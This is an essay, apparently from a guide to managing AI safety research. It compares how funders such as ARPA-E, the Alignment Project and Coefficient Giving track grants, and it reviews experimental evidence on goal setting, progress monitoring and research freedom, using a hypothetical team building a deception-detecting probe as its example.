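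ARPA-E's *GOPHURRS Technical Project Management Aspects* (2024) gives instructions to teams working on burying power lines. Their quarterly report has a summary of under a page, up to two pages listing due or overdue milestones, about a page on risks to later milestones, 10 to 15 pages of data, and a short budget summary. The agency asks teams to show that they met a milestone, not just say so. Most of the review meeting is about due or overdue milestones.

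The report contains the team's own assessment, and ARPA-E responds with its rating, which may differ. ARPA-E uses the usual green, yellow and red, and reserves red for projects that are unlikely to meet their final targets or are so far behind that recovery is doubtful. Leaving the final rating to ARPA-E removes one source of optimistic bias.

Directors can also be biased towards projects they chose. If ARPA-E had funded the proposals with the highest review scores, 49% of its projects would not have been funded. A director who backed one of these over better-scored rivals may be reluctant to mark it red. However, 70% of projects changed director at least once, and Goldstein and Kearney found no significant link between a change of director and a project ending early or finishing red. You would expect new directors to be harsher if the original ones had been protecting projects they had chosen.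 This is only modest reassurance, because a project that ends early has less time to change directors, which could hide a difference.

### What the ratings predicted

Across all quarters, directors rated projects green 55% of the time, yellow 38% and red 7%. The ratings tended to persist.

| Rating this quarter | Red next quarter | Yellow next quarter | Green next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 66% | 29% | 5% |
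| Yellow | 8% | 71% | 21% |
| Green | 1% | 21% | 78% |

Projects rarely went straight from green to red, so a funder who watched for yellow ratings usually had at least a quarter's warning. If each rating depended only on the previous one, a red project would have a 26% chance of being red a year later and a 28% chance of being green. The 28% is probably too high because the table covers only projects that survived, since a project that ARPA-E ends has no next rating.

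The same director often gave both ratings, so some of this persistence may just be directors sticking to their opinions. The table can't show whether those opinions were right.

ARPA-E ended 25 of 440 projects early, or about 6%, and 22 of those 25 had a red rating at the end. (Elsewhere, the National Academies count only 234 completed projects, which would make it 11%.) Since 39% of projects had at least one red quarter, the agency ended only about one in eight to one in four of the projects that ever turned red, depending on which total is correct. It had no rule for ending projects, such as stopping after two red quarters in a row. The committee thought this was sensible, because a lead researcher's illness could cause two bad quarters in a project still worth finishing.

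Directors changed project plans much more often than they ended projects. At least 45% of projects had a milestone added or deleted, and the share with any change is probably higher, since the database often omitted new dates and targets. When a team misses a milestone, the director asks what the team learned and may then lower the target, postpone it or drop it. The director may also make later milestones harder if a team is meeting its milestones easily.

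Changing milestones suits research, but it makes a green rating harder to interpret. A project can return to green because the work improved or because the target got easier. ARPA-E did not systematically record why it changed milestones, so the committee couldn't tell which was more common. A funder could avoid this problem by keeping the old target on the form and adding a sentence to explain the change.

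In *Know when to fold 'em*, Goldstein and Kearney (2020) found that ARPA-E staff changed projects more in response to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects that staff cut short or gave less money were less likely to produce early research outputs than other projects that ended up about the same size, so having less money doesn't fully explain the difference. Goldstein and Kearney think that active management and a willingness to take risks at the start can together make public research funding more productive. They may be right, but a cut can itself disrupt a project, and ARPA-E had no comparison group of similar projects that it left alone.

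People can also agree more easily on whether a battery holds the promised charge than on whether a model is being deceptive. ARPA-E's directors all had research doctorates in science or engineering, and a safety funder that copied the colour ratings without hiring such people would get less reliable ones. According to *People, Places & Things* (2026), one of ARPA-E's founding programme directors became the founding chief executive of ARIA, the UK agency that funds AI safety research through its Safeguarded AI programme.

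### What AI safety funders ask for

Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), one of the largest funders of AI safety work, doesn't require formal written reports by default, according to its *Grantmaking Process*. The person who investigated the grant usually checks in periodically, commonly every six months, through a phone call or a short form. They ask about progress, difficulties and any questions that were still open when the grant was approved. Some grants, especially small ones, have no check-ins.

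The main decision comes when the grant is about to run out. If the grantee is eligible for more money, Coefficient Giving investigates again, paying more attention to what has happened since the last investigation. A typical investigation takes about 20 hours of the grantee's time.

Some grants require written reports for legal reasons. According to Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)*, when these reports go to a partner foundation, Coefficient Giving typically doesn't see them and doesn't use them when deciding on renewals, so it encourages grantees to "spend minimal time" on them. If a team put its bad news only in such a report, the news wouldn't reach anyone who could help.

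The UK government takes almost the opposite approach in the Alignment Project, which the AI Security Institute runs with a coalition of other funders. Its first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 research projects. For grants paid by the UK's science department, DSIT, the model agreement requires a performance report and a review every month. It also has a table where the two sides can list what the team will deliver for each instalment.

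Under the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, teams spend their own money first and claim it back, and can get a payment in advance only in exceptional circumstances. They must submit each claim by the tenth working day of the following month, and DSIT pays within 30 days of approving it. Money spent at the start of a month may therefore take two and a half months to come back. A university can probably manage this delay, but a four-person nonprofit could run out of cash even if it follows all the rules.

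| Funder | How often it checks | What the team provides | When it can stop paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARPA-E | Every quarter | A report of up to about 20 pages, and a meeting | Any quarter |
| Alignment Project, grants from DSIT | Every month | A performance report and a claim for money already spent | At each claim, or with 30 working days' notice if nobody has broken the terms |
| Coefficient Giving | Commonly every six months | A phone call or a form | Mainly at renewal |

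As with key results, monthly payments suit research better if the deliverables are tests. If the invented probe team's second instalment depended on scoring 0.80 on another group's data, honestly reporting a lower score would cost four people their salaries. The team would have no financial reason to hide a bad score if payment depended only on running the test and reporting the result. DSIT's model agreement leaves the wording of deliverables open, so applicants should consider it before they sign.

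Coefficient Giving's approach has the opposite weakness. A team whose project stalls in the second month of a two-year grant might have a pleasant call with the funder in month six and receive money for another eighteen months. A good investigator can ask hard questions on that call, but needs to know enough about the work to recognise a weak answer.

That knowledge is scarce, according to a former manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, which made many small grants for AI safety work. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the manager explains why the people running it chose to close it. One reason was that full-time grantmakers spend little time on technical work or on building organisations, and rarely understand an area deeply without years of earlier experience. A new Transformative AI Fund takes over part of the old fund's role and about a quarter of its remaining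 money.

The old fund sometimes published what its grantees had told it. In *Long Term Future Fund March 2024 payout recommendations*, for example, a student reported in a short message that he would graduate in March instead of June and wouldn't need the whole grant, which saved the fund money. The same document lists a $1,500 grant for computing time. A 20-page quarterly report on that grant would cost more to produce than the grant itself.

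### Looking for a stalled project in a public update

Many safety organisations also publish updates for donors, job applicants and other researchers. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* is a typical example. The centre works on preventing causes of large-scale suffering, such as conflicts between AI systems. One of its two research streams is about which personality traits AI models pick up in training. The other is about safe Pareto improvements, ways of handling a conflict that leave no party worse off than before.

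The update lists five publications on personality traits in six months, so that stream was busy. But it doesn't repeat the goals the centre set in January, mention any it missed, or show how the centre's beliefs about its main question have changed. A stalled project could produce the same kind of list, as the probe team did when it reported a dozen finished tasks a week while stalled.

The centre reports one change of direction, a decision to narrow the first stream to malevolent personalities, and plans to share a new agenda soon. It doesn't give a reason for the change, but because it disclosed the decision, the change isn't drift.

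It is more candid about the second stream, where it says very limited capacity is holding back progress. That is useful to know, but donors will probably read it as a reason to give more, so an organisation risks less by admitting limited capacity than by admitting that an idea isn't working.

Readers will learn more from the next update if they compare it with this one. The centre says it is building a benchmark to test how well models reason about safe Pareto improvements, and that three projects with 15 mentees should all lead to publications. If the winter update again says the benchmark is being built, a donor should ask why. Few donors will remember to check, so it would help if each update began with the plans from the last one and a sentence on what happened to each. Timaeus did something similar when it returned to its early doubts a year later.

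Organisations also use public updates for purposes other than reporting progress. About a third of this one covers fellowships, courses and ways to get involved, which makes sense for an organisation that needs more people. A funder who wants to know whether a project has stalled should ask the organisation directly.

### What a board needs that a donor doesn't

A donor mainly has to decide whether to give again. Board members are responsible for the whole organisation and can usually replace its leader. They need to know how many months of funding are left, who might leave, what legal trouble is coming, and whether one project is using people that another needs more.

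A board member reading the Center on Long-Term Risk's update might ask why only one of its eight summer fellows is working on the second stream, which the centre says is short of people, while six are working on the first. There may be a good reason, since the second stream needs people who know game theory and the centre is running a four-week course partly to find some. The question is one for the board rather than for a donor to the first stream, because only the organisation's leaders can move people between the two.

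Boards also need information that an organisation can't publish, such as the full text of Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, which the Long-Term Benefit Trust can read. Since 29 April 2026, Anthropic's scaling policy has also required the company to brief the Trust regularly and has let the Trust approve the outside reviewers of Risk Reports. This approval power makes the briefings more useful, because trustees who doubt what they hear can ask for an outside review and reject a reviewer who seems too friendly.

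But the company still prepares the briefings, and its announcement of the rule gives no minimum frequency or list of topics. Trustees therefore need a way to hear bad news that doesn't go through the people briefing them. In March, Anthropic said it had expanded the channels for staff to report possible breaches of the policy and added a way to ask about them informally. The Trust could ask at every briefing how many reports and questions had come in and what they were about. A long period without any would also be worth investigating.

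No AI safety nonprofit seems to publish its reports to its board. Nonprofits have good reason to keep these reports private, since an honest one may discuss a struggling employee or a donor who is about to leave. But this leaves new organisations with few examples to copy, and outsiders can't tell whether boards hear about problems before donors do.

A nonprofit can avoid writing everything twice. According to *Our Support*, the Esmée Fairbairn Foundation, a UK funder, asks for an annual progress report on most grants but accepts one that the charity has already written for its trustees or another funder. A director who knows that funders will read the board report may make it more cheerful. I think it would be safer to share only the part about the research with funders and keep a separate section for the board on money, staff and disagreements.

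### What reporting costs

The US Department of Energy has a programme that pays fusion companies when they reach agreed milestones, which is a stricter form of tracking than ARPA-E's. According to *Retrospective on the Design and Implementation of the Milestone-Based Fusion Development Program* (2026), milestone reviews, payments and contract changes tended to take months instead of weeks. The department had trouble finding expert reviewers without conflicts of interest. Companies often felt that reviewers delayed the department's confirmation by asking broad questions unrelated to whether the company had met the milestone.

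Yet most of the companies also said the reviewers' criticism was extremely valuable. The problem seems to be that the department used one meeting for two purposes. It could have checked the milestone against its written criteria, paid the company, and held the wider discussion separately. AI safety funders would have at least as much trouble finding independent reviewers. A commenter on the Long-Term Future Fund's closure pointed out that, because the field is so small, many grants will go to the grantmakers' friends and former colleagues.

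How often a team should report depends on how long each report takes to write. Suppose a funder supports a four-person team for a year, and the project has a 10% chance of stalling. Suppose also that the team wouldn't stop by itself, but the funder would spot the stall in the next report and end the work immediately. On average, the stalled work would continue for half the time between reports. The table adds the work the team can expect to lose this way to the time it spends writing reports.

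| Reports | Average wait after a stall | Expected work lost in a stall | Total with two-day reports | Total with half-day reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 2 weeks | 0.9 person-weeks | 5.7 person-weeks | 2.1 person-weeks |
| Quarterly | 6.5 weeks | 2.6 person-weeks | 4.2 person-weeks | 3.0 person-weeks |
| Every six months | 13 weeks | 5.2 person-weeks | 6.0 person-weeks | 5.4 person-weeks |

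Quarterly reports are best if each takes two days, and monthly reports are best if each takes half a day. Short monthly reports are the best option overall. These numbers overstate the benefit of reporting, since real funders sometimes miss a stall or take months to respond, but a funder who wants to hear more often should probably shorten the report first.

The case for light reporting is strongest when the funder trusts the team to stop by itself. If the chance of an unnoticed stall is 2% instead of 10%, two-day reports every six months lose the least time in total, at 1.8 person-weeks, compared with 2.1 for quarterly reports and 5.0 for monthly reports. Light reporting also leaves a team free to follow a surprising result without justifying it first, which is part of the argument for long-horizon grants. A funder with few technical staff may learn more from one careful investigation at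 renewal than from twelve reports it has no time to read.

If a team is new and has no track record, or if other people are waiting for its work, a funder could ask for a short report every month during the first grant and relax the requirement at renewal.

### A one-page report from the probe team

A short report is worth sending only if the funder can act on it. Suppose the hypothetical probe team has a $120,000 grant for the twelve weeks. At the end of week eight, after testing the wording of its instructions, the team could send the following report.

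| Part of the report | What the team writes |
|---|---|
| Question you funded | Can a probe detect kinds of deception that were not in its training data? |
| Answer so far | Probably not with our method. The probe scores 0.99 on our own data but only 0.61 on another group's, where 0.50 is guessing. |
| What we planned and what happened | Save activations by week three: two weeks late, because our storage software kept crashing. This cost six person-weeks. Test on another group's data by week six: done. Reach 0.80 on that data by week twelve: unlikely. |
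| What we learned | Neither more answers of the same kind nor five new wordings of our instructions made a clear difference. |
| Chance of reaching 0.80 by week twelve | 15%, down from 55% two weeks ago |
| Changes to the plan | We considered labelling thousands more answers and decided against it in week seven. |
| Money | $80,000 spent, $40,000 left |
| Decision we need by Friday | May we use the remaining time to compare the probe with a language model that we prompt to flag deception? If you say no, we will stop, write up the result and return what is left. |
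| When we would stop | If the prompted model scores below 0.80 by the end of week ten, we will stop then and return about $20,000. |
| How to check this | Our log, code and test answers are in the shared folder. A researcher outside the team reran the main test and also got 0.61. |

A funder who knows nothing about probes can see from the fall to 15% that the original plan is in trouble, and a funder with a technical adviser can ask the adviser to look at the test answers before Friday. The team could have written a more flattering but still accurate page about its 0.99 and its 2,000 labelled answers, but that page would have given the funder no reason to reply.

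## Experiments on goal setting and progress monitoring

Funders and managers who set milestones usually hope to get more work done and hear about problems early. Psychologists have run hundreds of experiments on whether goals make people more productive, though most of the tasks were much simpler than research. Some of the best evidence comes from experiments with people moving books, playing a business game or trying to lose weight.

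### Locke and Latham's theory

Goal-setting theory, which the psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham set out in 1990, predicts that people achieve more with a specific, difficult goal than with an easy one or an instruction to do their best. Barends, Janssen and Velghe (2016), in *Rapid evidence assessment of the research literature*, describe how this should work. A goal directs people's attention to the work that serves it, makes them try harder and keeps them going for longer. It also leads them to look for better strategies or use ones they already know.

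According to goal-setting theory, goals improve performance when people are committed to them, are able to reach them, and get feedback on their progress. Barends and colleagues examined 34 meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many others) and concluded that specific, difficult goals have a moderately positive effect on performance. The conditions are less certain, since one meta-analysis found no support for the central role of commitment.

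*Goal setting and worker motivation*, published by IZA World of Labor, describes a field experiment in a research library that is close to an ideal case for goal-setting theory. The library hired temporary workers to find and move about 35,000 books, without telling them they were in an experiment. Workers with a goal for the number of books per shift moved 15% more than workers without one. The gain was the same whether a librarian set the goal or the workers chose it, and adding a bonus for reaching the goal did not change their speed. But the difficulty of the goal did affect average output, which was highest with a goal of 150 books and lower, by about the same amount, with goals of 100 and 200.

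Some of the invented probe team's work resembles moving books. The team planned to spend ten working days collecting 2,000 labelled answers, and a 15% gain in speed would save it a little over a day. That saving is useful but small compared with what the team lost to its stall and its drift.

Goals may also help skilled people less. Barends and colleagues describe an experiment in which goals raised the performance of low-ability workers by 40% but had no effect on that of high-ability workers, probably because the goals weren't challenging for them.

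### What an effect size means

Experiments on goals measure performance in books, sales or correct answers, so a meta-analysis has to put them on a common scale. The usual one is

d = (M₁ − M₂) / SD

where M₁ is the average score of the people with a goal, M₂ is the average without one, and SD is the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.5 means that the average person with a goal does better than 69% of the people without one. With no effect at all, that figure would be 50%.

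*The Effect of Goal Setting on Group Performance* (Kleingeld, van Mierlo and Arends, 2011) has the most relevant figures, since most research is teamwork. Groups with specific, difficult goals did better than groups with vague ones (d = 0.80, from 23 effects), so the average group with a specific, difficult goal would outperform about 79% of groups with vague goals. The effect for group goals of every kind was d = 0.56.

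Goals for individuals inside a group were much riskier. Kleingeld and colleagues found a strongly negative effect on group performance when each member tried to maximise their own performance (d = −1.75), and a strongly positive effect when each tried to maximise their contribution to the group (d = 1.20). These estimates rest on only six and four effects respectively, so their exact sizes are unreliable, but a large difference in that direction is plausible. For example, a probe researcher whose personal goal is to finish a paper has a reason not to spend two days repairing the storage software that everyone needs.

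The figures also say little about groups in real workplaces. Kleingeld and colleagues remark on a "striking lack" of recent field studies in organisations.

### Complex tasks and learning goals

Locke and Latham's theory assumes that people already know how to do the task. In a simulation of air traffic control, Kanfer and Ackerman found in 1989 that beginners with a specific, high target did worse than beginners who simply tried to do their best. They argued that beginners need their limited attention to work out how to do the job, and that worrying about a target uses some of it up.

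Winters and Latham (1996), in *The Effect of Learning versus Outcome Goals*, tested learning goals on 114 business students who had to draw up schedules. A learning goal is to find a certain number of ways of doing a task well, while a performance goal is a target for output or a score. On a simple version of the task, students with a performance goal for correct schedules did better than students told to do their best. On a complex version, students with a learning goal did best.

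The experiment whose task looks most like research is by Seijts, Latham and colleagues (2004), in *Goal Setting and Goal Orientation*. They had 170 business students each run a simulated mobile phone company for 13 simulated years, one per round. The companies began with 7% of the market. In each round, students could change prices, advertising, research spending and other factors, and could pay for information about the industry and its customers. After the eighth round, the government deregulated the industry. The strategies that had worked best, such as spending more on advertising, became less effective, and students had to discover that alliances and cost-cutting now worked better.

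Seijts and colleagues told all the students that market share was the most important measure of success, then randomly assigned each student one of three goals.

| Goal | Students | Average market share at the end | Students who reached 21% | Average time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a market share of at least 21% | 61 | 6.4% | 1 (2%) | 91 minutes |
| Find and use at least six strategies for gaining market share | 50 | 11.1% | 8 (16%) | 102 minutes |
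| Do your best | 59 | 7.5% | 6 (10%) | 95 minutes |

Students with the 21% target finished, on average, with a smaller market share than they had started with. They did no better than students told to do their best, and the small difference between those two groups could easily be chance. Students with the learning goal clearly did better than both groups, and their advantage over the 21% target group was about d = 0.6 over the whole game. They also bought more information and were more confident that they could gain market share, and Seijts and colleagues' analysis suggests that this is how the goal helped them.

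The students who aimed at market share were the least likely to get it, but the target may have been too high. It was three times the starting share, and only 15 of all 170 students reached it. Students' commitment to the target also fell as the game went on, as one would expect if they were giving up. A target of 12% might have worked better, just as 150 books worked better than 200.

The learning goal also contained useful advice. Students read that thinking about strategies leads to better results, and that earlier players had found it difficult but possible to identify and use six strategies, so they knew there were several good ones to find. But nobody can tell the probe team how many ways there are to make a probe work on unfamiliar deception, or whether there are any.

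Latham helped found goal-setting theory and is an author of both experiments, so evidence from other researchers is useful. *A meta-analysis of induced achievement goals* (Noordzij, Giel and van Mierlo, 2021) pooled 90 studies with 11,247 participants. Encouraging people to master a task improved their performance more than encouraging them to outdo others or giving them no goal, but it didn't improve their motivation. This supports the general idea, though studies of this kind usually encourage a frame of mind rather than set a specific goal, such as finding six strategies.

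The evidence for learning goals is weaker for teams than for individuals. Brown and Seijts (2006) trained 38 student teams to set learning goals, to set outcome goals or to do their best, and the teams with learning goals performed worst. Brown and Seijts suggest that the teams didn't need learning goals because the course had already given them checklists of good teamwork behaviour. That may be right, and the sample was also small, with roughly a dozen teams per group. Kleingeld and colleagues unexpectedly found that task complexity made no difference to how much group goals helped, perhaps because few of the group tasks in their meta-analysis required people to discover something new.

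### Whether tracking progress helps people reach their goals

*Does Monitoring Goal Progress Promote Goal Attainment?* (Harkin, Webb and colleagues, 2016) pooled 138 experiments with almost 20,000 participants. Each experiment randomly assigned some people to a programme that encouraged them to check their progress, for example by weighing themselves daily or wearing a step counter. The comparison group checked less often, in another way or not at all.

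The programmes made people check their progress far more often and improved their results by 0.40 standard deviations (d = 0.40), so the average person in a programme did better than about 66% of the comparison group. In 21 of the experiments, Harkin and colleagues could also test whether the extra checking explained the improvement, and they found that it explained at least part.

The true effect may be smaller, because journals are less likely to publish small studies that find nothing, and the pattern of results suggested that some were missing. A standard correction, which estimates the missing studies and adds them back, reduced the effect from 0.40 to 0.19. Harkin and colleagues think this correction goes too far when results vary as much as these did. In the larger experiments, with at least 35 people in each group, the effect was 0.33. Even an effect of 0.19 would make a five-minute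 daily habit worthwhile, but it would be hard to notice in a team of four.

How people tracked their progress seemed to matter.

| How people tracked their progress | Effect on reaching the goal (d) |
|---|---|
| In private, telling nobody | 0.19 |
| In private, then reporting it to someone | 0.47 |
| In public | 0.55 |
| Without writing it down | 0.29 |
| Writing it down | 0.43 |

These results moderately support the use of daily posts and written logs. A researcher who posts an update in Slack both records and reports their progress, while one who keeps a log that nobody else reads gets only part of the benefit. However, the results come from comparing different experiments, and programmes that asked people to report their progress may have differed in other ways, such as having more enthusiastic staff. Harkin and colleagues call for experiments that directly compare reporting with not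 reporting.

The most useful finding for a research team may be that people reliably changed only what they tracked. People who tracked a behaviour, such as how many snacks they ate, changed that behaviour a good deal (d = 0.79) but did not reliably change the outcome they wanted, such as their weight (d = 0.14). People who tracked the outcome improved it (d = 0.62) but did not reliably change any particular behaviour (d = 0.17). Two of these four estimates are based on eight studies or fewer. Still, the pattern fits the probe team, whose count of labelled answers rose while its score on the other group's data did not.

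Almost all of this evidence is about health. The experiments covered weight, diet, exercise, blood pressure, blood sugar, asthma and depression, and the effect size ranged from 0.66 for depression to almost zero for the use of healthcare services. According to a summary on a Southern Methodist University blog, the goals also included time management, which is probably the goal most similar to office work.

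According to Harkin and colleagues, tracking helps because it shows people the gap between where they are and where they want to be, so that they can correct their course. This is much easier for a dieter, who can see the gap on the scales every morning and knows roughly how to close it, than for a researcher, who often can't see it. During the stall, the probe team did know every day that its activations weren't ready, but that didn't help it get the storage software working.

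Tracking can also backfire. In one study that Harkin and colleagues describe, people who wore a meter to track their ultraviolet exposure spent more time in the sun, used less protection and got more sunburn than people without one. The readings may have reassured them. A team that sees its probe score 0.99 on its own data every week could similarly become overconfident.

None of these experiments tested whether tracking helps people notice that a goal is not worth pursuing, which is often what a research team most needs to know.

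### The dispute over "Goals Gone Wild"

In *Goals Gone Wild*, Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues (2009) argued that management researchers had oversold goals. They accepted that specific, difficult goals can raise performance, but thought that researchers had largely ignored the harm goals cause. They compared goals to a prescription drug and wrote a warning label for managers, with ten questions to consider before setting a goal.

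Several examples of harm attributed to goals are corporate scandals. In the early 1990s, the retailer Sears gave its car repair staff a sales quota of $147 an hour, and they began overcharging customers and doing unnecessary repairs. Ford set out to build a car that weighed under 2,000 pounds and cost under $2,000, and its managers approved the car without carrying out some of the safety checks. These cases can't show that the goals caused the harm, because many companies set demanding goals without cheating or endangering their customers.

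In one of the experiments the professors cited, students proofread a paragraph that contained errors of grammar and of content. Students told to do their best were more likely to correct both kinds than students given the specific goal of correcting one kind. Narrowed attention is a particular danger in research, where the most valuable observation is often one that nobody was looking for. The probe team's error analysis could show that its model lies more often about dates than about people, but someone reading errors only to raise a score might not ask why.

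Demanding goals also made people take more risks. In an experiment described by IZA World of Labor, people chose between a safe option and a risky lottery. The safe option was chosen by 37% of those trying to do their best, compared with 11% of those with a demanding goal. Groups may react similarly. In tower-building experiments, van Mierlo and Kleingeld (*Goals, Strategies, and Group Performance*, 2010) were surprised to find that groups with only a vague goal cooperated and performed well. They concluded that difficult quantity goals may push groups to take risks when a task requires both speed and accuracy.

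A research team that needs a large improvement may be right to drop a safe method for one that is unlikely to work. But a target can make people take that risk even when the safe method would have been more useful.

The evidence on cheating comes from an experiment in which people scored their own work anonymously. Those given a specific, challenging goal overstated their results more often than those told to do their best, even when there was no bonus for reaching the goal. People who narrowly missed their goal were the most likely to overstate their results.

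A team that has just missed a target can repeat the test and report the best score, which has the same effect as inventing a number, something few safety researchers would do. Suppose a probe's true accuracy is 94% and the team wants to report 95%. On a test of 400 answers, the probe has just under a one in four chance of scoring at least 95% by luck. If the team draws five separate tests of that size and reports the best result, the chance rises to almost three in four. Each decision to retest might seem reasonable, because the team can always find a small flaw in a test set that gave a disappointing score.

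Locke and Latham replied angrily. They objected that the case against goals rested largely on anecdotes, and wrote that the critics should "abandon their roles as reporters with an axe to grind", as CBS News reported. *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild* (2009), the critics' answer, says that Locke and Latham accepted the experiment on cheating but asked whether it was "a typical finding". Locke and Latham also pointed out that they had been among the first to warn managers about the dangers of goals.

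In their answer, the professors agreed that the finding wasn't typical, but said this was because hardly anyone had looked. In most laboratory experiments on goals, participants have no opportunity to cheat or neglect anything important, so the experiments can't reveal these harms. Their example was the painkiller Vioxx, which passed its clinical trials. The first reports of heart attacks were mostly anecdotes, and the manufacturer withdrew the drug only after five years and more than 80 million prescriptions. Latham and Locke (2009) continued the argument in the same issue of the journal with *Science and Ethics*, whose subtitle is a question about what should count as evidence against goal setting.

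Later work gave some support to each side. A second experiment on cheating, also described by IZA World of Labor, varied the difficulty of the goal. People with high goals produced the most work, but they were also three times as likely to overstate their results as people with easy goals or none. Barends and colleagues describe the effects of goals on unethical behaviour as rather small and linked mainly to extremely high goals combined with money. Both descriptions can be right if few people cheat in the first place. IZA World of Labor adds that most evidence of harm still comes from laboratories, and that field studies able to show cause and effect are rare.

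The professors seem to have been right that these harms are real and that researchers had studied them too little. But they didn't show that the harms usually outweigh the benefits, and nearly all the experiments that found a harm also found better performance on the main task. The dispute matters less for research teams than its tone suggests, because the two sides largely agree about complex work. In the last question on their warning label, the professors recommend considering learning goals in complex, changing environments, and Latham had helped produce much of the evidence for such goals. The professors also reasonably doubted whether managers can tell when a task is complex enough to need a learning goal, or how difficult to make that goal.

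### Choosing between a target and a question

Suppose the hypothetical probe team has to choose its goal for the second half of the project. One person suggests reaching 95% accuracy, and another suggests finding out why the probe fails on new prompts.

In *Learning versus performance goals*, Seijts and Latham (2005) recommend setting a learning goal when people mainly need new knowledge or skill rather than more effort. This applies to the probe team, because neither more data nor new wording has raised its score on the other group's dataset, and nobody knows what would.

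The accuracy target also doesn't specify which data the probe should be accurate on. The team could meet the target using its own dataset. If it chose a test in which 95% of the answers were honest, even a probe that never flags anything would meet the target.

"Find out why the probe fails" is a poor learning goal because it is nearly as vague as "do your best". Students in the business game had to find a set number of strategies in a fixed number of rounds. The team could commit to testing three more explanations by the end of week nine, such as that the probe is responding to the length of an answer, to its topic, or to the fact that a model is playing a role. It could also commit to writing down in advance what it would expect to see if each were true.

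As with key results, the team could still meet this goal with careless tests. In an experiment on choosing shares, people with difficult goals for both the quantity and the quality of their choices sacrificed quality. Someone outside the team should therefore check the tests before the team counts them. The whole team should also share the goal, since giving each person an explanation to defend would discourage them from helping to disprove it.

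The team should keep measuring its score on the other group's data every week without setting a target for it. The students with the learning goal knew that market share was what counted in the end, and Harkin and colleagues' results suggest that people who track only their activities may see no change in the outcome. Writing the score in the log and presenting it at the weekly meeting would add the benefits of recording and reporting it.

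It would also help to decide in advance what to do about a bad result. Barends and colleagues report good evidence that people reach their goals more often when they make "if–then" plans, though almost none of it comes from workplaces. The team's log entry from week seven ended with such a plan.

An accuracy target becomes more useful once the team knows what is wrong. If the team found that the probe was responding to answer length, and balancing the lengths in its training data raised the score to 0.78, the remaining work would be mostly careful and familiar. "Reach 0.80 on the other group's data by Friday" would then be a good goal, provided the team ran the final test only once.

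## Studies of targets, monitoring and freedom in scientific work

Most experiments on goal setting last an hour or two, and the participants are rarely scientists. Studies of working scientists are more relevant to safety teams, but cause and effect are harder to establish in them because funders choose which scientists to support and strong departments attract strong people.

### Howard Hughes investigators and scientists on government grants

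The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) usually funds a specific biomedical project for three to five years, and a scientist who wants the grant renewed needs to show results. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private charity, appoints scientists for five years and lets them change direction whenever they like. Its first review is fairly lenient, but later reviews are demanding. Anyone who loses the appointment gets two more years of shrinking support.

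Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, tested whether these terms lead to more creative science. They compared 73 scientists whom Hughes appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists who relied on NIH grants and had won prestigious early-career awards, such as the Pew and Searle scholarships. They chose award winners because Hughes picks outstanding people, which would have made the average NIH grantee a poor comparison.

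The economists estimated each scientist's chance of a Hughes appointment from their career so far. They gave more weight to the prizewinners who looked like probable appointees but weren't appointed. Then they compared how much each group's output changed:

effect = (Hughes after − Hughes before) − (others after − others before).

Subtracting each group's earlier output from its later output removes lasting differences in talent. The difference between the two groups' changes then leaves out anything that affected everybody, such as a general rise in the number of papers.

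On this measure, a Hughes appointment raised a scientist's output by about 39% and nearly doubled the number of their papers in the top 1% for citations. It also increased the number of flops by about a third. A flop was a paper cited less than the scientist's own least-cited earlier work, after adjusting for the papers' ages.

The extra flops from Hughes scientists are slightly weaker evidence of riskier bets than Azoulay and colleagues took them to be, because anyone who publishes 39% more papers will probably publish more bad ones too. As a share of all papers, flops hardly changed, while the share in the top 1% rose by roughly 40%. The papers' subject keywords are better evidence of exploration, because they changed in ways that suggest new lines of inquiry.

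Selection could still explain part of the result. The Hughes panel may have known about a promising unpublished experiment, or noticed something in an interview that publication records don't show. If the panel was good at identifying people close to a breakthrough, those people would have outperformed their peers even with NIH grants instead.

Money and prestige also make the comparison hard to interpret. Hughes support is generous and its investigators can often hold government grants alongside it, so they could hire more people and buy better equipment. The Hughes name attracts strong students and may attract citations. A funder that copied the five-year term without the money and prestige might get a much smaller effect, and the comparison can't show how much smaller.

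The study also provides little evidence about new researchers. Everyone in it had already won a competitive award and run a laboratory, whereas many AI safety projects depend on people in their first year or two of research.

### Paying people to explore in a lemonade stand

A laboratory experiment can separate the effect of a pay scheme from the effects of talent and money. In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, Ederer and Manso (2013) had people run a computerised lemonade stand for 20 rounds. In each round, participants chose a location, price, colour, and amounts of sugar and lemon, then saw their profit and one piece of customer feedback.

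Everyone began with a letter from the previous manager, who had done fairly well selling strong, sour, expensive green lemonade in the business district and had never tried anywhere else. Small changes to the recipe brought small gains. The best location was the school, but it needed sweet, cheap, pink lemonade, so someone who moved there and kept the old recipe would do badly at first.

Ederer and Manso randomly assigned people to five pay schemes. Pay was in francs, at 100 to the dollar.

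| Pay scheme | Participants | Choices outside the business district, rounds 1–10 | Selling at the school in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 francs a round, whatever the profit | 51 | 60% | 60% |
| Half the profits from all 20 rounds | 46 | 51% | 40% |
| Half the profits from rounds 11–20 only | 47 | 82% | Just over 80% |
| The same, but the game ends after round 10 if total profits are below 800 francs | 71 | 47% | 45% of those who continued |
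| The same threat, with 250 francs for anyone whose game ends early | 78 | 59% | 65% of those who continued |

People who earned nothing from the first ten rounds explored the most and made the highest average profit, 111 francs a round. People who earned a share from the start mostly adjusted the old recipe and averaged 96 francs. Exploring reduced early profits surprisingly little, since average profits in the first ten rounds were similar under the first three schemes.

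People on the fixed wage risked nothing by exploring, yet they explored less than people whose pay depended on profits in the last ten rounds. Only 55% of them kept careful records of their choices and results, against 82% of the other group, and they spent about a quarter less time on each decision. These results are some evidence against the idea that researchers simply need to be left alone. A fixed salary probably does less damage in a laboratory than it did in this experiment, because safety researchers usually care more about their problem than participants care about an imaginary lemonade business.

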